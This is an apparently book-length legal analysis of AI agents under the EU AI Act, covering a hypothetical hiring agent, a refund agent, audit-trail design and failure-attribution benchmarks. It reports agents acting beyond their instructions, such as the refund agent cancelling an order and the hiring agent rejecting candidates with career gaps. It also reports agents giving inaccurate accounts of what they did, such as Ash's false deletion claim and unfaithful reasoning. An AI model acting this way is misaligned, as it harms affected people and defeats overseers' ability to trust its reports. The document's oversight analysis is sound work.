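Suppose Maes, a heating company in Ghent with 180 employees, advertises for a dispatcher and receives 240 applications. Eva, the personnel manager, tells an AI agent to pick the 20 best people to interview and turn down the rest. The agent searches the company's shared drive for clues about what makes a good dispatcher. It finds the files of the three longest-serving dispatchers, none of whom had ever been out of work for more than six months. It then rejects all 38 applicants with a longer gap in their CVs. Of these, 31 are women, most of whom had stopped work to look after children, and several of the others had been seriously ill. Eva sees 20 strong candidates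 and doesn't know that the agent used this rule.

An AI system is high-risk if its provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, intends it for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) mentions an exception for systems that don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. Maes couldn't rely on that exception, because the agent decided whom to reject, and because the exception never covers systems that profile people. Letting Eva choose among the 20 wouldn't help either. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, human involvement doesn't affect the classification.

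We assume for now that a software company sells this agent specifically for recruitment. We also assume that it is 2028, because most of the duties described here don't apply until 2 December 2027.

### What the provider owes the employer

Maes can supervise the agent properly only if the provider gives it the means. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that explain the agent's purpose, its accuracy, how well it works for particular groups, its known risks, the data it needs and how to interpret its results. The provider can't describe a ranking method that the agent hasn't invented yet, but it can set limits, such as which files the agent may open and which criteria it may not use. It can also report test results. If the agent penalised career breaks in 60 of 500 trial vacancies, the provider should tell its customers.

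Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, overrule a result and stop the system, and the safeguards must match the agent's level of autonomy. Stopping the agent doesn't help someone who has already received a rejection, so it would be better to show Eva the proposed criteria, and the names they would exclude, before the agent writes to anyone.

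Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the Act's requirements suit agents. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate, which assumes a right answer exists, but there is no single correct list of 20 dispatchers. They also note that a model's developer can't anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools and settings. The rule about career breaks came from three files on Maes's drive that nobody at the provider had seen. These problems are good reasons not to rely on accuracy scores, and they make Maes's own checks more important.

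### The duties in Article 26

As the deployer, Maes must take measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to the provider's instructions. Suppose the instructions told customers not to connect the agent to personnel files, and Maes's IT administrator connected the whole shared drive because that was quicker. The administrator would have broken the rule, and nobody would need to explain why the agent used the files to establish that. But if the instructions didn't mention personnel files, Maes could follow them and still shut out 38 people.

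Maes must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eva has the authority, but she can't tell from a list of 20 names how the agent chose them. She has to ask for the method and look at the people the agent excluded before she approves anything. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without humans. The approach seems workable here, because hiring takes weeks and the shortlist is an obvious point to stop and check. It would be much harder if the agent rejected each applicant within minutes, and Maes would have to give up some of that speed.

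If Maes controls the input data, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Three long-serving dispatchers are a poor sample, but nobody at Maes selected them. It makes more sense to treat Maes as controlling everything on its own drive that it let the agent open, not just the files it chose itself. Otherwise, an employer would have fewer duties the more freedom it gave its agent. This reading is harder to apply to applicants' social media pages, which the agent might find on its own.

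Maes also has to monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination. Maes could check an ordinary screening program's scoring rule once a year, but an agent may use a different rule for each vacancy, so Maes has to compare the rejected applicants with the successful ones every time.

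That comparison may need sensitive information, such as health data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It allows deployers to process such data to detect discrimination, under strict conditions, but doesn't require them to check for discrimination.

Maes must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, Maes may hold little more than the shortlist, so its contract should give it access to the remaining records. The logs are useful only if they record why the agent rejected people.

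Finally, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants that such a system is involved in decisions about them. Maes doesn't have to describe the method, so a sentence in the job advertisement may be enough for the applicants. None of the 38 would learn from that sentence that their career breaks had counted against them. The three dispatchers were arguably affected workers too, although Maes couldn't have known in advance that the agent would study their files.

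If data protection law requires a separate impact assessment, Maes must use the information the provider supplied under Article 13 to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

### Assessments, explanations and fines

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Maes is exempt, but a public hospital using the same agent to hire a dispatcher would not be. The hospital would have to describe how it planned to use the agent, whom this might affect, what could go wrong, how it would respond, and how people would oversee the agent.

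The hospital can't assess a ranking method that doesn't exist yet, but it can assess how much freedom it is giving the agent, for example by asking what would happen if the agent took career breaks into account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments, and that deployers must update them if relevant elements change during use. If a new ranking method counts as such a change, the hospital might need an update for every vacancy.

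Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For the 38, the main element was the gap in their CVs. If Maes has a record of the rule, an honest explanation would give them good evidence of discrimination. Without a record, Eva could ask the agent, but it might invent a plausible reason, as PocketOS's agent may have done in its confession.

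A court should reject any argument from Maes that Article 86 covers only decisions the deployer takes and that nobody at Maes took this one. Otherwise, employers could avoid giving explanations by removing the last human from the process.

A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so Maes, with a turnover of €40 million, would pay at most €1.2 million. The company is fined, not Eva. Breaches of Articles 27 and 86 aren't on the Act's list of those that carry this fine, so the penalties for them depend largely on national law.

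### When the employer becomes the provider

Maes could have used its general office agent, which already handles its email, instead of buying recruitment software. In that case, it would matter how the agent's maker describes the product.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give providers a reason to ask what customers will foreseeably do with an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats this as the threshold question.

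| What happened | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| The maker sells the agent for any office work and doesn't clearly exclude recruitment | The maker, according to the draft guidelines |
| The maker clearly excludes recruitment, but Eva tells the agent to rank applicants | Maes |
| The maker clearly excludes recruitment, and the agent ranks applicants without being asked | Unclear, and possibly nobody |

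In the second case, Maes becomes the provider under Article 25, because it changed the agent's purpose in a way that made it a high-risk system. (A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk.) Maes would have to manage the agent's risks, write technical documentation, assess whether the agent meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. Maes is a heating company and knows almost nothing about the model, so it could hardly do this.

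Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give the new one documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that protects the maker therefore also leaves Maes without this help. It would be sensible for Maes not to use a general agent for hiring, but Eva may not know this, and she can type the instruction in ten seconds.

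*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how deployers might avoid becoming providers by changing a system's prompts instead of retraining its model, and arguing that this isn't a substantial modification. That might work for an already high-risk system, but it wouldn't help Maes, because a single sentence in a prompt can change what a general agent is for.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a safety test for agents, discusses an employee who uses a general agent to filter applications. It concludes that the agent's maker has the provider's duties, even though the employee started the high-risk use. It bases this on a remark in the draft guidelines that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, but probably reads too much into it. Arthur Cox takes the remark to be about whether human involvement removes high-risk status, and Article 25 expressly covers deployers who change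 a system's purpose.

*Boiling the Frog* also points out that, under the draft guidelines, linked AI systems that serve one high-risk use count as a single high-risk system. If one agent summarises CVs, another scores them and a third books interviews, their maker can't avoid the high-risk classification by describing each job as clerical.

### An agent that takes up recruitment by itself

Now suppose the maker has clearly excluded recruitment, and Eva only asks the agent to book interviews for Tuesday, which has 20 slots. The agent finds 240 applications in the inbox and ranks them because it can't invite everyone.

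On a strict reading, the system's intended purpose has not changed. Article 25 applies when a deployer or another third party modifies that purpose, but the agent isn't a legal person and can't alter the provider's documents, which define the purpose. So even though 38 people lost their chance of an interview, the agent would not be high-risk and Maes would have none of the duties in Article 26.

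On the other hand, Maes uses the agent under its own authority, and Eva left the agent to choose, whether or not she realised it. But a provider has to fulfil many of its duties before anyone uses the system. If every stray step could change an agent's purpose, a company could be in breach before anyone there knew it had become a provider.

A more workable test would look at what people do once they can see the result. If Eva discards the ranking, the agent's purpose hasn't changed, but if she interviews the 20 or gives the same instruction for the next vacancy, Maes has made recruitment one of the agent's uses. This test resembles ratification in agency law, and it could similarly reward people for not looking at the result. A court could deal with that by asking what Eva should have noticed. It would be hard to miss that only 20 of the 240 applicants had an invitation.

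A written exclusion might not protect the maker either. If its agent ranks people whenever it finds CVs, the exclusion doesn't describe the product very well. The European Commission wants exclusions to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials, but its general principles don't mention blocking the excluded use in the software. A maker could train its agent to stop and ask before it ranks applicants. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be a good place to recommend this safeguard.

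### What applies today

In December 2026, Maes has few of these duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

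| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Making clear to people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |
| Duties for recruitment and other Annex III uses (Articles 13, 14, 25, 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 |
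| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus doesn't postpone Article 86, but its right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Annex III is already clear enough for the right to apply now, but a court would probably disagree. Data protection law already gives applicants a similar right if the decision was fully automated.

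The ban on inferring emotions could affect Maes now. The Commission interprets it as covering recruitment, so Maes could be breaking it if the agent decides to judge recorded video interviews by how nervous the applicants look, even if nobody asked for the analysis. New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. They apply to a deployer only if it uses the system to produce such material, so a deployer wouldn't break them just because its agent produced such an image unprompted.

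For some agents, the high-risk rules will start later than December 2027. If the provider has put a type of agent on the market before then, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers often replace the model inside an agent, so many agents will probably lose this exemption quickly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

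### Agents outside the high-risk list

Annex III wouldn't have covered most of the agents in the earlier cases. The kitchen shop's agent handled refunds and PocketOS's agent wrote code, and neither use is listed. As long as the agent's maker had clearly excluded high-risk uses, the shop would have no duty under the Act to assign a competent supervisor, keep logs or suspend the agent. The shop would have to support its staff's AI literacy, but not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

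If the maker hadn't excluded those uses, the refund agent would be high-risk under the draft guidelines. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so read literally, it would cover the shop even though the shop never used the agent for anything on the list. Few makers will want their products in that category, so they will probably write careful exclusions, and most general office agents will then fall outside the high-risk rules.

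Annex III lists uses of AI by area, such as hiring, education and policing, but the damage an agent can do depends largely on its permissions. An agent that can delete a company's database usually isn't covered, even though one that ranks applicants for a part-time job is. One argument for keeping the list short is that a small shop can't run a compliance department. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but only in areas already listed. Regulating agents according to their permissions would probably require new legislation.

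The Act still partly covers general agents, because it also regulates the models inside them. Companies that make the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a voluntary code of practice calls for these companies to test how a model behaves when it uses tools and pursues a goal over time, and to consider dangers such as hacking and loss of control. These tests are relevant to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but they are unlikely to reveal that an agent rejects people with gaps in their CVs.

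Enforcement is also divided. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the EU's AI Office generally has sole responsibility for supervising it, while Belgian authorities supervise Maes. The Belgian authorities can ask the AI Office to act against the maker, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If Maes and the maker blame each other, no single authority can easily investigate both.

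The 38 applicants can complain to an authority under the Act, but their best route to compensation is anti-discrimination law. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination can't depend on proof of fault. Unless Maes could justify the rule about career breaks, it could be liable to the women the agent rejected, even though nobody at Maes had thought of the rule.

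## Audit trails that trace each decision to its source

The applicants Maes's agent rejected would find discrimination much easier to prove if the agent had recorded its rule about career breaks. An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what an AI agent did and what led to each step. A court or an employer would use it mainly to trace a harmful step to its source, which could be the user's instruction, the deployer's configuration, a text the agent read, another agent, or the model itself.

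### The record of one cancelled order

Suppose the kitchen shop's agent had kept a full record while it worked through the refund backlog. The caterer had asked for a refund on a cracked bowl and was still waiting for the pans in the same order. The entries about her order might look like this:

| Entry | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delegation | On Tuesday the manager, using a personal login, tells the agent to clear the refund backlog by Friday | Who gave the agent the job, and in what words? |
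| 2. Permissions | The agent has a staff login, which the administrator created in March and which allows refunds and cancellations | What could the agent do, and who allowed it? |
| 3. Versions | The exact model, the version of the refund agent, and its standing instructions | Whose product was it, and how had they set it up? |
| 4. Inputs | The caterer's request, a photo of the bowl, her order, and a help page explaining that cancelling an order closes its request | What did the agent have in front of it? |
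| 5. Options | The agent writes that it could ask the warehouse about the bowl or cancel the order, and that cancelling is quicker | Did it consider a harmless alternative? |
| 6. Tool call | The agent sends the command to cancel the order | What exactly did it do? |
| 7. Approval | None requested, because the confirmation rule covers only payments that the agent makes itself | Could a person have stopped it? |
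| 8. Result | The order system cancels the order, refunds £640 and closes the request | What happened? |

The manager said nothing about cancelling orders, and no other agent took part. The agent seems to have got the idea from the help page. It could act on it because the administrator had given it a full staff login and the engineers' confirmation rule didn't cover cancellations. So the step came from the configuration, the help page and the model together, and the caterer's lawyer could identify who made most of the human decisions behind it.

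Slightly different log entries would point to different people. If the agent had read a customer's email with a hidden instruction to cancel every open order, the shop would look more like the victim of an attack. If a warehouse agent had requested the cancellation, an investigator would also need that agent's record and would need to know who had chosen the agent. If the shop had chosen it badly, the claim would be for negligent selection, but if the refund agent had chosen it, Gabison and Xian expect negligent supervision to fit better.

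Showing that a step came from the model itself is harder. An investigator could run the job again from the same point with one thing changed. If the agent cancels the order in 70 of 100 runs with the help page and in 5 of 100 without it, the page clearly mattered. If it still cancels in 65 of 100 runs without the page, the tendency probably lies in the model or its standing instructions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody can blame a failure on something earlier in the run without actually running such a comparison. The shop could do this only if it had kept the full inputs and the developer still offered the same version of the model.

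Sometimes no agent took the step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a content filter had crashed 45% of the runs in a widely studied set of failed runs. The software around the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A good record therefore has to cover that software as well as the agents.

### Making the record hard to alter

After the caterer complains, someone at the shop might be tempted to change the approval entry to "approved by the assistant". Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format that would expose this. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same hash. Each entry contains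 the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 8 = SHA-256 (contents of entry 8 + hash of entry 7)

SHA-256 is the name of a standard method for calculating hashes. The check works as follows:

1. Someone changes the approval in entry 7, so the hash of entry 7 changes.
2. Entry 8 still contains the old hash of entry 7, and anyone who recalculates it will notice the mismatch.
3. To hide the change, the person has to rewrite entry 8, and then every later entry.

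A person who controls the whole log can do all that rewriting in seconds, so the protection works only if an outsider holds something to compare the log with. The shop could, for example, send its latest hash to an independent company every hour. Digital signatures also help if the signer is someone with no reason to cheat. Under AGTP-LOG, a draft submitted to the IETF, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge its own record. But if the shop runs that platform, the caterer still has to trust the shop.

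Linking entries also doesn't prove that they were true when the agent made them, or that the agent recorded everything. Ash, an agent in the OpenClaw experiments, reported that it had deleted a secret that was still on the mail provider's server. The result in entry 8 should therefore come from the order system, not the agent's own account. The order system's log can also reveal missing entries. If it shows 260 cancellations and the agent's record shows 250, ten are unaccounted for.

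### Rules and standards for keeping records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For other high-risk systems, the logs must provide a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose.

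That is rather vague for an agent that makes its own plan. If the log showed when the agent rejected each applicant but not why, the company that sold Maes its recruitment agent might argue that it had complied. The applicants would reply that traceability in hiring has to include the reason, and they would have the better argument, but the article doesn't settle the question. Like the other high-risk rules, the article won't apply to recruitment until December 2027, and it would probably never apply to the refund agent.

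Engineers are trying to fill in the details. Sharif designed the format partly to meet Article 12. It requires fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and the outcome. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) compares the record-keeping requirements in several sets of rules and proposes a format for recording agents' conversations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet, but these documents are only drafts. Anyone may submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed.

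IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) addresses decisions that pass through several companies, which one company's log can't fully trace, however good it is. If the refund agent asks a payment company to return £640, the payment company sees only that request, not the manager's instruction behind it. Under the draft, a record of who wanted what, and who had authorised it, would travel with the request from one system to the next. An investigator could then follow the chain from the instruction to the payment, even if it ran through four companies.

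For that to work, the companies need a common way to refer to an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, so that others could look up information about it, such as its past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, describes tools for attribution, which means linking an agent's actions to a person or company. Registering owners would be enough to find the shop, but an identifier for each copy would also show which of the shop's five agents had cancelled the order, and therefore whose instructions it was following.

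Tobin South and colleagues suggested in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) that users give their agents signed digital credentials stating what the agents may do on the user's behalf. If the manager had signed a credential for refunds only, the order system could have rejected the cancellation. The credential would also have been good evidence of what the manager authorised, though not of what the manager understood about the agent.

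In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make some of this compulsory. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI acknowledged the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would let consumers send registered AI agents to large online platforms, and the agents would have to keep auditable records in real time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would find or write standards for checking an agent's identity, registration and actions. According to *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary from Warner's office, an agent would also have to make clear to a website that it has valid authorisation. The draft Warner published in June already called for limited-scope credentials that a user could revoke immediately (DLA Piper, 2026).

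The bill is still in committee, and it concerns consumers' agents, so it wouldn't cover an agent that a shop uses to handle its orders. It also doesn't decide who bears the loss if an agent with valid credentials does something its user didn't want. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Even with a perfect record of the request, the credential and the booking, the user and the hotel could still disagree about whether "good" covered a room at $900 a night.

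### How often investigators find the right step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models can read such records. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together to answer a question. Three experts divided up the logs and marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They then discussed the doubtful cases and checked one another's work. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

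The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and tried three methods. It identified the right agent most often, in 53.5% of failures, when it was given the whole log at once. It identified the right step most often when it went through the log one step at a time, but only in 14.2% of failures. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it hardly ever found the right step.

Results have improved a lot since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked newer models to find the step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model first map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace how an error had spread. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to compare the wording of the steps in a failed run. These studies used Who&When, its larger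 successor Who&When Pro, and TraceElephant, a set of about 220 failures with fuller records.

| Study and method | Failures tested | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 35.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, map of dependencies | Who&When | 52.7% |
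| Deng and colleagues, map of dependencies | Who&When Pro, 300 logs | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues, trained program | Who&When Pro | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, trained program | TraceElephant | 27.1% |

The high scores all come from Who&When Pro, and they are probably a poor guide to real disputes. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's makers took successful runs, inserted an error, and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the right answer certain, but an inserted error may stand out in a way that a natural one doesn't. After Duan and colleagues hid the content words, their program still found 86.8% of the errors, which suggests that it partly recognised the form of an inserted error. On agent software that it hadn't seen in training, it scored 49%, no better than always choosing the last step.

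The best methods find the exact step in a natural failure about half the time. That isn't good enough to prove a claim by itself, but it could save an investigator a lot of reading. In another test on natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program had the right step among its first three guesses 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that their three methods were more reliable over many failures than in any single one, and all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. That may be enough for an employer deciding which agent to fix, but the caterer has to prove what happened to her order.

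The contents of the record matter at least as much as who reads it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TraceElephant, reports that an AI investigator found the right step in 30.3% of failures with complete records, but in about 17% when it had only what the agents had written, without the inputs or the description of the system. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the job raised the figure to 33.3%, and removing only the inputs reduced it to 19%. In the refund case, an investigator without entry 4 wouldn't know about the help page and might conclude that the model had thought of cancelling by itself.

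### The agent's own account of its reasons

Entry 5, in which the agent lists its options, is the least reliable part of the record, though it looks like the most useful. Like an explanation given afterwards, it may not match what caused the action. The model has learned to write reasoning that looks sensible and leads to good answers, which isn't the same as describing its own calculations.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured the mismatch. The researchers gave models exam questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If a model switched to option C when given the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, and an exam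 question differs from a refund request, so the exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

In a more recent study of models that investigate failures, Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read the shorter Who&When logs. For one of these models, Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the failed step in 47.6% of cases, but the model itself named it in at most 14.3%. When the researchers strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that produced the answer, the model's score rose to 30.2%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the model hadn't, but the model's answer was still a poor guide to the information inside it.

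Investigators should therefore treat entry 5, where the agent wrote that cancelling was quicker, as a lead to check. If the agent still cancels the order in a rerun where speed makes no difference, speed wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one. The timing of the explanation also matters. Reasoning written before the cancellation could have affected the choice, because it was part of the text the model was working from. An explanation the agent gives on Friday, when the manager demands one, comes too late to have done so, which was also one weakness of the "confession" from PocketOS's agent.

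### From the record to a responsible person

A sceptic could reply that even a complete record shows only what happened, not who should answer for it. The benchmarks support this objection. Suppose one agent invents a stock figure and a second agent, assigned to check figures, fails to catch it. Under the definition in Who&When, the first agent made the decisive error, because its mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker, since the run could still have recovered until the check failed. Both teams could read the same log correctly and still name different agents. *CatchBench* (2026) also notes that a run may contain poor steps besides the one experts marked as decisive.

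Courts face the same choice between the engineers who left out a confirmation step and the assistant who was supposed to be watching. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a diagram to help them, the Operational Agency Graph. People, companies and AI agents are its points, and an arrow shows that one of them influenced another. Each arrow gets a label describing the influence and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, for how much it matters legally. AI agents appear in the graph but can't carry any blame. A court sets the weights by considering three things:

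- what goal someone gave the agent, as evidence of intent;
- what harm the agent's own predictions and warnings pointed to, as evidence of what people could have foreseen;
- how well its safeguards worked, as evidence of care.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. If the developer had rewarded the agent mainly for collecting data quickly, and the agent had logged a warning of probable copyright infringement before carrying on, the developer's arrow would be heavy and the user's light. But if the user had told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

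A court might weigh the refund case like this:

| Influence on the agent | Evidence | Possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' design | They required confirmation for payments but not for cancellations | Heavy |
| Administrator's login | It allowed cancellations that the job didn't need | Heavy |
| Owner's decision to run it without approvals | The product offered approvals, and the owner declined them | Moderate |
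| Manager's instruction | It set a goal and a deadline and left out the method | Light |
| Developer's training | The model sometimes acts on unclear instructions without asking | Light, unless the developer knew of similar cancellations |

With the graph, a lawyer has to state which decision mattered and why, and the assistant is no longer the obvious culprit merely because she was nearest. But the weights are still opinions, and two experts could draw the same arrows and disagree about every weight. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the judge or jury must set them. Much of the evidence also comes from outside the agent's log. The caterer would need design documents, test reports and emails to show what the engineers knew, and she would have to obtain them through the court.

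A warning in the log doesn't necessarily show that anyone foresaw the failure. Wang and colleagues read 95 failed runs in full and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. A developer who ignores hundreds of such warnings would struggle to deny foresight. But a single line that no person read doesn't show what anyone knew, and is better evidence that someone should have set up an alarm.

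In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) doubts that tracing will always lead to a person. Different companies supply the model, the agent and its tools, and the combination changes with each request, so there may be "no traceable causal connection" between a decision and any human. Burgess would instead hold each party responsible for what it accepts from another: the agent's software for acting on the model's suggestion, each tool for carrying out the agent's request, and the owner for the agent as a whole.

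This rule has the advantage that the shop would answer for the cancellations wherever the idea came from, and Railway would answer for accepting the command to delete PocketOS's database. But the rule works only if the party that accepts could have refused, and a small shop whose supplier replaces the model overnight has no real chance to refuse the new one. Burgess also thinks that users who agree to a tool's terms generally take on the risk of using it, which would favor the companies that write the terms.

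The sceptic is therefore right that a record can't settle which of these rules to use, but it can settle many disputes about the facts. If the entry on permissions showed that the administrator had asked for a narrower login and the owner had refused, most people would shift most of the responsibility from the administrator to the owner, whichever rule they preferred.

### Privacy, cost and the temptation not to record

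A full record of the refund backlog would contain hundreds of customers' names, addresses, complaints and kitchen photographs. Sharif proposes keeping personal data out of the log by storing only hashes of what the agent read and wrote. Someone who still has the original email could then prove that it was the one the agent read. But if nobody has kept the original, the hash is useless for explaining the decision. The experiments with TraceElephant suggest that losing the inputs seriously damages an investigation.

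A reasonable compromise is to keep the hashes in the log and the originals in a separate encrypted store, which a few people can open when there is a complaint. The shop could delete a customer's photographs after a year without breaking the chain of hashes. Short pieces of information, such as phone numbers, are harder to protect because anyone can hash every possible number and see which one matches. Adding a secret random string before hashing prevents this.

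Reading the records will often take more work than storing them. At the experts' pace of 27 minutes per failure, checking the 260 cancellations by hand would take 117 hours. In that time, the two temporary staff could have handled a good part of the backlog. A company that runs billions of agents can't read its logs without software. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare break-in although it had the records. Automatic checks are much faster. Duan and colleagues' program needs about nine thousandths of a second per run on an ordinary processor. Such a program can't yet find faults reliably, but a simple rule could have flagged an unusual number of cancellations on Wednesday.

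Somebody also has to hold the logs. Like Maes, the shop may depend on records kept on its supplier's servers, which is awkward if it wants to sue that supplier. A contract could guarantee access, but a button to download its records would be more realistic for a small shop on standard terms. An independent log-keeper would be more trustworthy than either side, but it would hold sensitive information about many businesses in one place.

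The hardest problem is that a detailed record can be used against the people who keep it. OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in June is the best available evidence for a negligence claim over Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to write less down, or to delete its logs after 30 days. American law only partly discourages this. A company generally has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it has no general duty to create logs. A federal judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

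To give deployers a reason to keep records, courts could presume that a missing entry would have helped the claimant. The EU's Product Liability Directive already lets courts presume that a product was defective when its manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The presumption against deployers would be unfair to a shop whose supplier offers no logs, so it should apply to whichever company could have kept the record and chose not to.

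Careful companies also have their own reasons to keep records, because they need evidence for the defences that California still allows under its ban on blaming the AI. For example, a shop would want to prove that it had tested its agent on 1,000 old requests and restricted the agent's login. But a company that had taken no such precautions would be better off without a log, so a legal duty to keep one matters most for the companies least likely to do it voluntarily.
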